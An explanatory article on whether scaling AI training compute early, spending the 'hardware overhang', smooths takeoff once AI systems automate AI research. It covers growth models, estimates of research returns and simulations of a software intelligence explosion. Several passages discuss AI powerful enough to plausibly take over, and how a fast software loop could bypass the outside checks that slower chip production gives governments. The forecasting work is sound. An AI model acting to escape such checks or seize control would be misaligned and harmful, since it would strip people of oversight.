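# Whether spending the hardware overhang smooths takeoff once AI automates AI research

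## What is a hardware overhang, and why might spending it smooth takeoff?

A hardware overhang is computing power that exists, or that someone could quickly buy, but that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI. It matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. If a large overhang exists when takeoff begins, a developer could use it all at once, and AI might suddenly become more capable than safety methods and laws could handle at the time. Some people conclude that developers should scale up early, so that less unused computing power remains for a later leap. Critics reply that early scaling does little to smooth takeoff once AI systems do AI research themselves, because progress could then come from better algorithms on existing chips.

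### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

AI systems have become more capable because developers train them with more computing power, or compute, and because researchers find better algorithms and training data, which get more capability out of the same compute. The growth of compute is fairly easy to track. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that AI methods get from a given amount of compute, is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold.

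Researchers often multiply the two to get effective compute, A × C, where C is the physical compute in a training run and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting date. Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 500 units for the next model, and its researchers have found methods that get three times as much out of each unit. Effective compute has risen from 100 to 3 × 500 = 1,500, which means the lab would have needed 1,500 units of physical compute to reach the same result with the old methods. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, used this measure in a 2023 model of takeoff and gave the example that one arithmetic operation using 2025 software might be worth ten using 2020 software.

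The formula treats a tenfold gain in chips and a tenfold gain in methods as equivalent. Epoch AI calls this an oversimplification, since some methods help large training runs far more than small ones. The formula still gives a convenient unit, and it shows that AI can have unused potential in chips that nobody has yet put into a training run or in methods that nobody has yet found.

### What people mean by an overhang

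Writers have used "overhang" for both kinds of unused potential and for other things. The short post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that some friends of its writer gave several different answers when asked what the phrase meant, and it recommends dropping the phrase or defining it every time.

An older usage of "hardware overhang" concerns running AI systems rather than training them. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists by the time the software for one arrives, so many more systems soon follow the first. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. On those figures, the training cluster alone could run 1,250 copies.

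More recent uses of the term mostly concern training. *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests that the best candidate for a standard definition is how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts uses a similar definition and suggests measuring the overhang in factors of ten of training compute. A developer could scale up by moving existing chips from other work to training and by using available money to buy more.

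The reserve of existing chips appears very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Little of OpenAI's share went into the final training runs of its models. It split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that the final runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments and other exploratory work. If that ratio still held in 2025, final runs took roughly 5% of OpenAI's compute and less than 1% of the world's.

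Almost all of the other 99% is in use, though. Companies use those chips to run experiments, answer users' questions and choose which advertisements people see. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reported that by the spring of 2026 demand had pushed up rental prices even for four-year-old chips. "Unused" therefore means "not used for the largest training run". A developer who wanted the chips would have to take them from its own customers and researchers, or outbid somebody else.

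A lab can reassign chips it already has faster than it can turn new money into more chips. *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a lab that raised ten times its usual budget tomorrow could not have ten times the chips next month. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that even if such delays slow the growth of a lab's total stock of chips, the lab might keep enlarging its training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a bigger share of that stock.

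"Overhang" can also mean room to improve algorithms on existing chips, even when no chips are spare. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed the phrase "post-AGI compute overhang" for a gap of this kind. The first AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work) will probably run on far-from-optimal algorithms. The commenter meant the gap between its intelligence and that of a better design, found through AI-aided research and trained with the same compute. "Software overhang" is a plainer name for this. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a similar idea, in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* avoids this ambiguity by counting investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs.

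The smoothing argument depends on the training-run meaning of "hardware overhang". A bigger training run this year leaves less room for a sudden increase in training compute next year, but it does not reduce the stock of undiscovered algorithms in the same way.

### The case for spending it early

The best-known statement of the argument is in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the company's thinking in February 2023. He wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff that follows could be slow or fast. Altman said many at OpenAI considered soon and slow the safest combination, because shorter timelines seemed to make coordination between developers easier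 and seemed more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

Altman wrote nothing more about the overhang and left out most of the reasoning. Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz (2023) tried to supply it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the conclusion, but they wanted to write a version that Altman would recognise as his own view.

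They argue that sudden change is dangerous because a jump in capabilities can outpace existing safety and governance in a single step. Developers will also probably use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe (GPT-5 to align GPT-6, in their example), and this is more likely to work when the gap between generations is small.

Hadshar and Lintz then connect the suddenness of takeoff to compute, and find it plausible that the overhang is smaller now than it will be later. A new chip technology or a sudden influx of capital could sharply increase the supply of compute. A moratorium on large training runs would create an overhang directly, since chip production would continue while the runs stayed the same size. A leading lab that uses all the compute it can get therefore leaves less for a later jump, but it also reaches AGI sooner.

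The reason to accept earlier AGI, according to Hadshar and Lintz, is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Safety researchers could by then experiment on very powerful systems, and governments, which tend to regulate in response to events, would have some to respond to. Hadshar and Lintz concede that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better than a short wait followed by one, but they present a case that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. Spending the overhang looks best if it brings AGI forward only moderately or lengthens takeoff a great deal.

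Readers of the post estimated the value of this trade, though they had no data for their figures. One guessed that it gives up about six months now for three months later, so it is worthwhile only if time during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as time before it. Another thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for AI safety research, which would easily justify the trade.

The premise most open to doubt is that the overhang will grow if developers hold back. Hadshar and Lintz note that this may not hold if competition intensifies, presumably because racing labs would leave few chips unused anyway. They also list the future course of the overhang among the points the whole case depends on. A lab's own conduct can also work against the case. A later post, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, makes that charge in its title about Altman's plans for more chips.

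### A tenfold reserve in numbers

Suppose the world's largest training run uses 1 unit of compute and algorithms do not change. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the largest run reaches 10 units after about 17 months. Now suppose a regulation instead holds the largest run at 1 unit for those 17 months, while chips accumulate at the same pace, and then lapses overnight.

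| Month | Largest run, overhang spent as it appears | Largest run, held back and then released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 17 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Both paths end with the same amount of compute. On the steady path, compute rises by about 14% a month, and people can study models trained with 2 and 5 units before anyone trains one with 10. On the other path, almost a year and a half of that growth happens in the time of one training run. If algorithms improved equally on both paths, they would multiply both columns by the same factor, and the final step in the right column would still be nearly tenfold.

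The table assumes complete catch-up, which is probably too strong. AI Impacts contrasts it with the opposite assumption, that a lab which pauses merely resumes at its old rate, so a 17-month pause sets capabilities back by 17 months and no jump follows. It places the truth somewhere between the two. A developer learns from each scale how to train at the next, so a run ten times larger than anything before it would go worse than one that built on intermediate steps. Capable models also bring in the revenue and investment that pay for bigger ones, and a lab that has stood still has less of both. Nor is there a sudden jump if the limit rises gradually or never lifts. For these reasons AI Impacts calls the blanket claim that slowing AI creates an overhang and speeds up later progress "far too strong". The nearly tenfold figure is best read as the most that this reserve could deliver at once.

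A reserve of compute can also make progress suddenly faster without an immediate jump in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between rival countries using a takeoff model in which compute doubles every six months and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. A lab that stops for a year restarts with four times the compute, so it progresses twice as fast as it would have from the same level of capability without the pause.

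### Smooth is not the same as slow

Altman wrote of a "slower" takeoff, and Hadshar and Lintz of a "slow, continuous" one, but smoothness and slowness are different. A takeoff is smooth if neither the level of capability nor its growth rate jumps suddenly, and slow if it takes a long time. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the blogger Raemon complained that people confuse the two and gave a reason to expect smooth takeoffs to be, if anything, shorter: when progress is smooth, AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously uses it for that until near the end. Early spending could therefore remove the jumps and still leave very little time. Hadshar and Lintz's argument depends on takeoff being both smooth and slow, because safety work that proceeds one generation at a time requires small steps and enough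 time for each.

Gan's model shows how uneven a takeoff without jumps can be. Takeoff in the model starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with compute growing steadily. Yet the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only three, largely because research at the end is ten times as productive, for the same compute, as it was at the start. These numbers are illustrative, and the 18 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

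People also disagree about where takeoff begins. According to the commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally discussed takeoff as something that follows AGI, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano included part of the run-up to AGI. Spending the overhang during the run-up is a direct way to prevent a leap around the start, but its effect on the later stages is less obvious. In the 2023 statement, Altman wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that he expected the final stages of the transition to go pretty fast even if it began slowly.

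## Why might automated AI research undo the benefit?

Altman's expectation that the final stages will be fast points to the main objection to early spending. The objection concerns the period after automation, when AI systems do essentially all the work of human AI researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that soon after automation it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. They could improve network architectures, training methods, data and the software around the models without waiting for new factories.

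### The objection step by step

The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After AI systems automate AI research, the pace of progress depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve.
2. Buying and using more chips today does not use up the algorithmic improvements still to be found.
3. So closing today's hardware gap does little to change the pace after automation.

The second premise is nearly right. Researchers find some methods only because bigger runs let them experiment at a new scale, so scaling up brings some discoveries forward. But a lab that uses more chips to automate research sooner will do so with less mature algorithms, which leaves more for the automated researchers to find.

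Even if both premises are true, automated AI research might not undo the benefit. Algorithms could set the pace of progress while chips set the pace of algorithms, because AI researchers run on chips and test their ideas on them. Automation would undo the benefit if the software loop were strong, meaning that each round of improvement speeds up the next on a fixed stock of chips, and if a lab's unspent chips would add little to that loop. If the loop is weak, software progress on fixed chips fades and the supply of hardware sets the pace again. If the loop is strong but spare chips would greatly speed it up, the number a lab has in reserve when automation arrives still matters.

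### How strong is the loop on fixed chips?

A note by Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen started an exchange among AI safety researchers. It defines a "software-only singularity", or software-only acceleration, as growth that keeps speeding up because AI supplies ever more of the labour in software research while compute stays fixed. But Greenblatt and Mallen asked a slightly different question, whether a leading developer could build AI powerful enough to plausibly take over without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above trend. If AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, they estimate about a 75% chance that this is feasible and about a 60% chance that it happens. New chip factories take a long time to build, so a developer who could manage without them probably would.

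The note lists the hardware overhang as a separate route to the same outcome. A developer could demonstrate a strong system, attract investment and buy many more of the chips that factories already make. This route and the software loop don't depend on each other, so early spending could close off the hardware route without preventing the software loop.

In *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks thought these probabilities were too high. He thought AI progress had come from scaling up hardware, algorithms and spending together. Hardware production has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, so the historical trend already includes that lag. He saw no reason for algorithms to start "running away with the game", or to become unusually important at exactly the level where AI could take over.

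Greenblatt answered that there was a roughly 50% chance that software-only acceleration was feasible. He meant an increase in effective compute of more than 500-fold above trend, or more than about five years of ordinary algorithmic progress. He estimated that algorithms had been improving three- to fourfold a year, while hardware grew fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold, after a discount for people working in parallel. A growing workforce of AI researchers could make large gains on fixed chips if labour had produced most of the improvement, but would soon stall if hardware had.

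Marks observes that research labour and compute have grown together year after year, so the record fits many different ways of dividing the credit between them. It neither shows nor rules out that software progress can accelerate on its own, because nobody has yet seen research labour multiply while the number of chips stayed fixed. Greenblatt had to rely on guesses and a few poll questions, which suggested that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly.

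Greenblatt's first calculation contained an error. In *All of deep's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous commenter deep redid it with a standard growth model of research, in which progress on fixed chips accelerates if a certain ratio is above 1, and got a ratio of 0.9. Greenblatt accepted the correction but added a missing step. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency may give about two doublings of AI research labour, because better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. This raised the ratio to 1.8, and the discussion led him to put the chance of feasibility at perhaps 60%.

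In *All of Tom Davidson's Comments + Replies*, Davidson estimated a similar ratio. He started from data on computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers came with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. He raised this to about 4 to account for more capable AI and for improvements after training. He then lowered it to 3 because a fixed stock of chips means no growth in compute for experiments, and to 1.7 because it also leaves no new hardware scales to explore. Finally, he adjusted for ideas becoming harder to find, which gave a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

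Plausible changes to the inputs can move these results across the threshold. The 0.9 estimate assumes that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's more recent best guess of tenfold would raise it to about 1.7 if nothing else changed, and the ends of Epoch AI's plausible range, twofold and fiftyfold, would give 0.5 and 2.8. A strong loop is perhaps somewhat more likely than not, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle whether the first condition holds.

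Greenblatt also disputed what Marks had said about hardware. AI companies' spending on chips had grown three- to fourfold a year, far faster than world chip production, because the companies had taken a growing share of that production. AI then used about a fifth of the output of TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, and on the existing trend it would need more than TSMC's entire output by 2027. On this account, AI companies had been using up a hardware overhang for years, and the growth it allowed would have to slow once it ran out.

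Marks inferred from this that progress would fall below its historical trend, but that AI capable of taking over might still arrive before manufacturers had time to expand. If such AI took until about 2040, Greenblatt expected a long winter, in which the economic value of AI grew slowly, followed by faster progress. This complicates the smoothing argument. If companies use up the reserve well before AI research is automated, progress could be unusually slow in the years just before automation, and a software loop that started then would change the growth rate more abruptly than one that started while hardware was still growing fast.

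### What would unspent chips add?

The idea that spare chips matter a great deal after human-level AI predates today's training runs. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a then familiar argument that cheap processors more powerful than the brain would lead to human-level AI within two decades, but they doubted that software would follow so readily. Sandberg's summary of their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives their reasons. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They suspected that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that people must do one after another, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 working for ten years.

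The date of human-level AI then determines how sharply progress continues after it. If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will run on the largest computers that researchers can afford. Little computing power will be left to run more copies, and hardware growth will limit how fast progress continues. If the software is hard to write, hardware will be far ahead by the time somebody writes it. There will be a large overhang, and developers can immediately run many copies of the first human-level AI, or very fast ones. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. Sandberg raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, though he doubted that anybody would want to.

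This is an early form of the smoothing argument, and automated research weakens one step of it. Hardware growth limits an early takeoff only if the first AI systems cannot find much better software for the machines they already run on. Sandberg noted that software improvements often seemed to allow bigger jumps in performance than hardware did. AI researchers that think faster than people might also finish a series of experiments and reach new insights sooner. Training a model also now takes far more computing power than running it, as the GPT-4 figures showed, so even an early automated researcher would probably work alongside many copies of itself.

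Shulman and Sandberg were still right that chips affect how fast AI researchers can work, and Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. He took the speed of research to be proportional to

compute^0.4 × labour^0.6

and counted ten times as many parallel workers as 10^0.7, or about 5, times the labour. After automation, chips supply both the experiments and the workers. Ten times the chips would then speed research up by 10^0.4 × 5^0.6, or about 6.6 times.

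A factor of 6.6 is large, so the second condition looks doubtful for a tenfold reserve. But training does not use up chips, and when a run ends, the lab can use the same machines to run AI researchers. Imagine two labs that automate research on the same day with the same algorithms, each with access to ten units of compute. One has been using all ten for years. The other has been using one, and brings in the remaining nine over the following week. Research at the second lab becomes 6.6 times as fast during that week, while research at the first lab has no such jump because it ran at the higher speed from the start. After that week the two labs work equally fast, so using the compute early made the change smoother but no slower.

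Early spending would slow the later pace only if it brought automation forward to a date when fewer chips exist, which is the case Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. If the compute available for research grows fourfold a year, a lab that automates a year earlier starts with a quarter of the chips and, by the same formula, about a third of the research speed. This slower start is a benefit, but a strong software loop would erode it. The lab would make up the lost speed, even with fewer chips, once better algorithms had multiplied its AI workforce about fifteenfold. Greenblatt's definition of software-only acceleration involves a much larger gain, of more than 500-fold. The benefit would therefore come mostly in the early part of takeoff, unless a shortage of compute for experiments held research back throughout.

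### No effect, a small effect or the reverse

The objection to the smoothing argument has three versions. In the most sweeping, early spending has no effect on the later pace. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports a narrow form of this. In the model, unused software efficiency is the largest overhang and the one that AI uses up fastest. If investment will reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, investing earlier does not change the maximum speed of takeoff. But two takeoffs with the same maximum speed can start very differently, and fewer chips would help most at the start.

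A more moderate version of the argument is that early spending removes a jump, or slows the first stretch, but leaves most of the later acceleration in place. The two premises support no more than this, and only if the software loop is strong. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year with compute held constant. If they are right, a lab already using every chip it could get would probably still see such a burst. Greenblatt's view also fits this version, since he treats spare hardware and a software loop as separate sources of fast progress and gives the loop about even odds or slightly better. Altman's expectations of a slower takeoff and fast final stages are also consistent with each other if spending the overhang has only a partial effect.

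Some critics go further and argue that early spending makes the later pace faster. In the same illustrative model, scaling up leads to a significantly faster takeoff if investment has not reached its maximum when takeoff begins. This conclusion requires some mechanism beyond the objection's premises, such as larger training runs that leave a lab with more computing power to run copies of its AI.

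Marks's reply counts against every version of the argument that relies on software alone. If hardware and algorithms have to advance together, progress after automation will depend on chips much as it does now, and a large stock of unused chips will remain dangerous.

### Time to study strong models first

Defenders of early scaling can reply that it may give people more time with strong models before automation begins, even if the pace of progress afterward stays the same.

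Suppose that automating AI research takes the ten-unit training run from the earlier example. A lab that scales up steadily gives people five months to study a model with half that compute, and 11 months to study one with a little over two units. If the lab instead stays at one unit for 29 months and then goes straight to ten, automation comes 12 months later, but nobody gets to study any models in between. Scaling steadily therefore trades those 12 months for five months with the five-unit model. If studying the weaker intermediate models has no value, the trade is worthwhile when a month with the five-unit model is worth more than 2.4 months without it.

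In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that stronger models would require new alignment techniques and tests. It planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of complex models, and later to help find new ideas for alignment. Researchers can do little of this work before the models exist.

Public warning matters too. According to Greenblatt and Mallen, if developers had to use AI to transform chip production before they could build the most dangerous systems, the world would see clearly how powerful AI had become. Other parties, such as the Dutch government and ASML, which makes equipment that chip factories depend on, would also gain a say. A software loop could let developers skip that stage. Strong models in wide use before automation might provide some of the same warning, but they would not make developers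 depend on anyone new.

The reply places the whole benefit in the period before AI does the research, and drops the claim that a smaller overhang makes takeoff slower after that. What people learn in that period helps only if it still applies to much stronger systems, and a fast software loop could produce several new generations of AI within months. Findings about how one model behaves may go out of date quickly. Security measures, reporting rules and agreements about when to stop would probably last longer. The extra months could also shrink, because the models that safety researchers study can help other researchers automate AI research sooner.

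The reply is also a better argument for reaching strong models early and then waiting than for racing on to automation. If the steady lab stopped at five units for a year, people would have 17 months with that model instead of five. However, chips would pile up during the wait and recreate the overhang that early spending was supposed to remove. OpenAI allowed for some restraint of this kind when it wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and that coordination to slow down at critical junctures would probably be important. If the software loop is strong, limiting training compute would not be enough at that point, because automated researchers could keep improving algorithms with the chips labs already had.

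## How can AI research speed up on a fixed stock of chips?

When automated researchers improve AI algorithms, the same chips can do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one is harder to find than the last. Economists have long modelled the balance between these two effects in ordinary research, and their equation shows when AI progress on fixed chips would speed up or fade.

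### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to study growth in whole economies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research, as do most other models of software-only acceleration:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ (delta) converts labour into progress. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to more researchers. Doubling their number doubles the speed if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year if β is 0, and by the same absolute amount,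 which is a shrinking percentage, if β is 1.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

While people do the research, g holds steady only if labs keep hiring. Once AI does all of it, the size of the workforce depends on the chips and on how efficiently AI uses them. In suitable units L = C × A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers. Putting this into the growth rate gives

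g = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal, in which case A grows exponentially. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β, so software-only acceleration requires r to be above 1. Greenblatt and deep were trying to estimate this ratio.

Forethought's 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an imaginary lab that makes progress by writing papers. The lab begins with one AI that writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. These doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress fizzles out even though the workforce keeps growing. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 50% more papers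 than the last. The second doubling then takes 1.5 months and the third a little over 1.1, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if nothing else limited it. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 0.6 in the first and about 1.7 in the second.

The equation L = C × A is exact only if A measures how efficiently AI runs. Most of the data measure how efficiently developers can train AI to a given level. More efficient training mainly gives a lab smarter researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers equal one smarter researcher. If each doubling of A equals c doublings of the workforce, the condition becomes c × r > 1. Greenblatt's revision from 0.9 to 1.8 amounted to setting c at 2.

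### What the chips do in the equation

Compute appears in the final formula only as the factor C^λ, so it affects how fast research proceeds but not whether it accelerates. A lab with a quarter of the chips passes through the same levels of efficiency in the same order, but with λ at 0.6 each stretch takes about 2.3 times as long. Research accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, however many chips the lab has, though a lab with ten times the chips starts at a higher speed.

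In this model, spending the overhang early can change how fast a software loop runs, but it cannot prevent the loop from taking off. With a quarter of the chips, progress that would have taken one year would take 2.3 years.

The formula leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments. Davidson and Houlden include them, and a fixed amount of compute for experiments again only multiplies speed. But the need for experiments lowers r, because extra labour then adds less. How much it lowers r is unsettled. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a model to data from four AI labs and got conflicting answers.

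### Tenfold faster in 17 months

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the equation. These are averages of the central estimates for three subfields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. For the first doubling, Chan, Winter and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

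| Doubling | Length in months | Months since start | A relative to start | Pace relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times the speed, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. This path counts as smooth because it has no jump, but the last four doublings together take less time than the first. If the pattern continued, A would become infinite before the end of the nineteenth month, so the equation must stop holding before then.

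The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data cannot separate λ from β well, and hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same r, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take 89% as long as the last, and progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. By then, efficiency would have doubled about 20 times, a millionfold increase.

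The example could also be too slow, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's systems. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a task that takes a person a working day. That many researchers would presumably speed research up immediately, before any feedback, which would shorten every doubling in the table.

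### Estimating r from human research

All estimates of r come from the record of human research. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growth in research labour must have offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of L then equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a broader version of this method that counts compute as well as people among the inputs. They assume that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1.

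Ho and Whitfill took the rate of software progress in each subfield from earlier studies and measured research effort by counting the subfield's papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, has the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

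Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, and paper counts are a weak measure of research effort in that field. For example, language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely out of computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the effort behind it. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

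Marks's point that labour and compute grew together applies to these estimates too, so r may be lower on fixed chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research needs compute in the same two-to-one proportion, all their estimates fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

Eth and Davidson had argued a few months earlier that r is probably above 1. They cited the image-recognition estimate that Davidson's calculation started from, 1.4 with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and central estimates for four less closely related areas: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Four of the five estimates are above 1, but most come from fields unlike AI research, and the image-recognition figure concerns the efficiency of training AI, not running it.

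Eth and Davidson argue that automating AI research would first give a one-off gain in speed. They estimate that the efficiency of both training and running AI has been doubling about every six months, and guess that a huge automated workforce would shorten this to a month or two. After that, the pace depends on feedback. If the doubling time starts at one month and r is 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. They think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today from chips and software together, and it would start from AI that can already do all AI research. Takeoff could therefore be fast for a while even if r is below 1.

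They also suggest that people could keep progress close to a steady exponential rate by putting up barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow. If that worked, it would smooth takeoff more directly than buying chips early, because it would act on the feedback loop in AI research.

### Simulating the burst

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one comes from a simulation of this kind of loop. It begins with AI that can replace every researcher at a lab with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time, using the rule

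next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. Each run draws four values at random:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
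| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

After every doubling, r falls by a constant amount, reaching zero when software reaches its limits, so progress eventually slows in every run. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the immediate speed-up on a survey and a simple economic model. The answers of the five AI researchers surveyed implied a 10-fold or 28-fold speed-up, depending on the question's wording, and the model gave 15-fold. They chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

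In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's runs, more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18%, more than ten years do. The same amounts of progress happen within four months in 41% and 12% of runs. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. They assume that software has supplied only half of that progress, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

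Under the rule with the median values, the initial jump in research speed makes software progress fast, and feedback mostly keeps it from slowing. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Feedback shortens it only slightly more, to just under 10 days, before r drops below 1 and the doublings grow longer again. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which equals six and a half years of software progress at the recent pace, or a little over three years of AI progress overall. If the workforce stayed at its starting size and there were no feedback, software would double only about 11 times.

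An eightfold jump in the growth rate is the kind of break that early spending is meant to avoid. The jump arises partly because the simulation begins at full automation. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the speed-up starts at 10% and builds, and the main conclusions about the size of the burst still hold. How abruptly progress speeds up may therefore depend more on how gradually AI takes over research than on r.

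### What else could slow the loop?

Diminishing returns and the limits of parallel work are already in the equation as β and λ, but treating these exponents as constant may overstate how much research can speed up. Tadepalli notes that researchers can make some easy gains only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Davidson and Houlden add that before AI systems can do all of the research, they will speed it up and make some of the easiest remaining improvements. By the time automation is complete, r may be lower than the historical record suggests.

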